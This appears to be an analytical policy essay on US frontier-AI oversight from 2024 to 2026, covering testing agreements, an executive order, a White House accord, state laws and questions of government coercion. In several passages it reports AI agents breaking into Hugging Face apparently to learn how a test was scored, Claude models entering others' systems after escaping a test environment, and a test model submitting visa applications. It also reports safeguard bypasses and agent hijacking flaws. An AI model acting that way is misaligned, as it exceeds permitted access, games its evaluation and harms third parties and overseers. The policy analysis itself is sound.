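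### Testing by agreement

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on evaluating risks. Trump's Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 but kept the agreements, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026.

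CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model, and a bad test result doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. In late 2024, American and British testers examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used methods that were already public and, in most cases, got past the safeguards they tested. Anthropic still released the model, and the testers noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

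The arrangement works better when a company wants the problem fixed. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company probably would have fixed them whoever had found them, so the case is good evidence of CAISI's skill but little evidence of its leverage.

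Cooperation doesn't protect a developer from other officials either. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 days after its own agencies had reportedly approved the launch. If approval gives a company no assurance, the company has less reason to volunteer its next model.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, Newsday reported. Earlier drafts had asked developers for 90 days of access before release. The version he signed on 2 June asked for 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A 90-day wait would have been longer than the gap between Anthropic's release of Mythos to selected users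 in April and its release of Fable 5 on 9 June.

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the process. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is supposed to work. The government develops classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and sets a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting White House officials and others, decides whether a model passes that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to a limited group of "trusted partners", and later more widely. The government helps to choose the partners and must protect the developer's secrets during the review.

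Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order also encourages early access for certain critical infrastructure operators. A hospital or water company could then repair its systems before attackers got a similarly capable model.

A test of ability has an advantage over Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, because a developer can't avoid it by training more efficiently. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder to train a model to do well or badly on it. But developers can't be sure beforehand whether a model will count, and because the benchmark concerns hacking, it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses. The NSA also needs access to a model to run the tests, so a developer that doesn't take part can keep its model from being classified until the public is using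 it.

The order sets no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues expect some practical disadvantages. A company that refuses may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner for someone else's model.

Under one clause, the order cannot be read as permission for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This reassured companies less than it might have, because the clause limits only what officials can do under that order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Anthropic's two newest models.

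The government then kept the resulting framework confidential. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, the structure and how the process operates. They also warned that sharing the terms only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. It is unclear whether the White House has since released the framework.

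The groups were right about the procedure. The test questions have to be secret, but there is no need to hide the rules for who may see a model, how long a review may last and how a developer can object. Senators trying to write an AI law also needed to know what the existing system required.

### From the summer's break-ins to the accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a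 test environment, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The evidence that the break-ins led to the accord is good but circumstantial. Under the accord, companies must keep their models from hacking and from entering computer systems "in unintended ways", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that wording to the companies' disclosures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.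 But *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) mentions suggestions from technology leaders that the industry should slow down or risk losing control of its models. The companies had their own worries, but without the incidents the accord would probably have been vaguer or come later.

Each signatory agreed to four layers of protection:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks.
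- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is a sensible design, similar to how banks manage financial risk. But laws require a bank's auditor to be independent, and a regulator can punish an auditor who breaks them. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor, decide what the auditor may see and keep the findings private. The board committee may be weak at Meta in particular, because Zuckerberg controls enough votes to replace its members.

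Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

### Deadlines without penalties

After the signing, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to oversee relations with the companies. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it can only ask the companies for testimony and documents. Even the weak Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887 could summon witnesses and demand papers from a railroad.

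The task force's leaders made their request sternly, telling the companies in October that late notification, poor corrective action and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Stan reported that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Instead, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

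The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met representatives of all six companies. Stan lists what they agreed.

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Sign up an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
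| Try to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year, anyone will be able to ask Meta for the name of its auditor. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not started work, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The board meetings are only something the companies "will aim" to hold, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

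Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the "critical areas" the controls must cover are not yet defined. Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that four AI developers founded in 2023. That should save time, but it could let the industry agree on a common position before officials hear from any one company.

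The audits may also change less than they seem to. Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside evaluators test some of their models for years before the accord. The government will have gained leverage if a company that had resisted outside scrutiny accepts it, or if an auditor gets to see something the company would rather hide. Nobody will know whether either has happened until the first audits are finished.

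### What Congress did not pass

On the day Trump signed the accord, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who sponsored the bill, promised to keep pushing for it. A single objection can block a bill when a senator tries to pass it without a full debate, so the episode doesn't show that most senators opposed it.

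Two other senators, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In 2025 they had proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. A separate bipartisan group was negotiating a compromise, but its members disagreed over how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*), and the talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

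The House was no closer to passing a law. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, stood beside Trump and the executives on 29 September and pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

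California lets each company write its own framework, so the state doesn't need to know more about AI than the developer does. But the attorney general can sue a company that breaks a promise it has published. In effect, the law adds a penalty to the sort of commitment that companies made voluntarily in 2023.

The threshold may soon let developers release some new models without publishing the report that the law requires for new frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it by Jared Kaplan's count, though California's total may differ because the state also counts computing used to adjust a model after its initial training.

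New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law starts the same day. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The September accord promises an auditor a year earlier, but a company can drop that auditor without breaking any law.

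The fines are small for companies of this size. At its June rate, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The laws still matter, because a state can sue a company and make it produce documents, and because employees who speak up have some protection. States can also use their older laws. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

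The federal government has been trying to remove state AI laws. Congress rejected a moratorium on them in 2025, and Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so these laws stand unless a judge strikes them down or Congress overrides them. In 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them and to create no new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

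Companies reasonably complain about having to follow fifty sets of rules, especially where the deadlines differ for no good reason. One federal law with binding duties would address that complaint. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them with anything binding, the September accord would become the main set of safety rules for frontier developers in the United States.

### Five explanations

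Many people in Washington would first point to AI's private origins. The government didn't build these models and knows less about them than the developers do, so on this view it has to ask for their cooperation. This explains some of what the agreements contain. For instance, officials needed companies to tell them about the summer's break-ins, and the accord relies on internal teams because only they can watch a model throughout its training.

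AI's private origins don't explain why the agreements are voluntary. California has a binding law, although its officials know less about frontier models than the NSA does. The European Union didn't build these models, yet it can fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A government that lacks information has more reason to require companies to report it.

The lack of a suitable statute is a bigger reason. No federal law gives an agency the general power to review AI models for safety, so a president who wants reviews soon has to rely on consent or stretch a law meant for something else. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law the most promising existing authorities. It also examines some less likely options, including the Atomic Energy Act. AI's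 private origins do weaken one of these authorities, because funding conditions have little effect on a company that takes little federal money.

Biden's officials faced this problem in 2023. They obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July, then used the Defense Production Act in October to require reports. Trump's officials had the same statutes but chose differently. They could also have asked Congress for a new statute, but instead they asked it to override state laws.

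Lobbying certainly influenced the result, but it is hard to say by how much. The industry spends heavily on politics, and the cut from 90 days to 30 was what most developers would have wanted. However, Newsday reported that several companies had planned to send executives to the signing that Trump cancelled in May. Some of them were evidently willing to be publicly associated with the earlier text, so Trump may have been less keen on it than they were. The industry is also divided, since Anthropic has asked for a law that would let officials block unsafe models.

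Trump's explanation is competition with China, which is a serious argument against delaying releases. If an American company holds back a model for three months while a Chinese one publishes something nearly as good, the United States loses part of its lead, and the delay may not make anyone safer. But audits and incident reports need not delay a release. Competition with China can therefore explain why the order asks for 30 days of access, but not why the accord makes audits optional.

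The administration's own preference for voluntary agreements probably matters most for 2025 and 2026. On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump's opposition to regulation also makes a law harder to pass, because Republicans have little reason to take risks for a bill he may veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus in Congress to that opposition.

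The administration is willing to compel AI companies. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and made the company switch off two models. But it has mostly avoided general rules, which would apply to every developer and also limit what officials may do. Agreements backed by occasional orders leave the president much more discretion.

Voluntary agreements have advantages. The companies signed the accord less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed the last of its four break-ins, and Congress does not pass laws that fast. Agreements are also easier to update than laws, and the 10^26 threshold shows how quickly a technical rule can become outdated. They can also prepare the way for laws. In 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and a year later California required large developers to do so. These are good reasons to begin with an agreement, but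 weaker reasons to still rely on one three years after the first White House commitments.

### Agreement under pressure

In American contract law, a party can usually escape an agreement if the other side made an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. Hard bargaining isn't enough, so a supplier that accepts a low price because it needs the business has still consented to that price.

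Governments have less freedom than private parties to bargain over speech. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked the distributor for cooperating and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecutions. The commission had no power to ban a book, and the distributor was formally free to ignore the notices, but the Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that the system was unconstitutional censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Court repeated that officials may persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is unsettled, so these cases may not protect a developer, but they still help distinguish a request from an order.

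If a developer refuses a voluntary agreement, the government might leave it off the list of trusted partners for a rival's model. That is an ordinary incentive, because the developer had no right to be on the list. Officials might also threaten to cut off the developer's foreign customers, which would take away business it already has. That threat is proper only if export law covers the model and the danger is the kind that Congress had in mind.

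OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, after Lutnick's reported warning, looks like the less voluntary kind. The company could have released the model more widely and sued if the government retaliated, but few companies expecting a share offering would consider that a reasonable alternative. But OpenAI also complained openly about the reviews, which suggests that it was not completely intimidated.

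The September accord seems much closer to a free agreement. Most of its terms are things a careful company would want anyway, the signatories decide the details, and no report describes a specific threat against a company that refused to sign. The executives did know what had happened to Anthropic in the spring and summer, and presumably none of them wanted to be conspicuously absent. But Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, and neither has obviously been punished so far.

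Some companies may even welcome government pressure. A developer that wants to spend another month on safety tests risks losing customers if its rivals don't do the same. If the government presses all of them at once, each can slow down without falling behind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has argued for slower development, might welcome a firm demand on the whole industry, though the same demand on Anthropic alone would only hurt the company.

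A company that gives in to this kind of pressure rarely goes to court, so no judge decides whether the official had the power to make the threat, and the public may never learn what the official asked for. A company on good terms with the White House might also get a gentler request than one that has criticised it. Congress could reduce these risks without passing a full AI safety law. It could require officials who ask a developer to delay or restrict a model to put the request in writing, name the legal power they would use if the company refused, and send a copy to the relevant committees.
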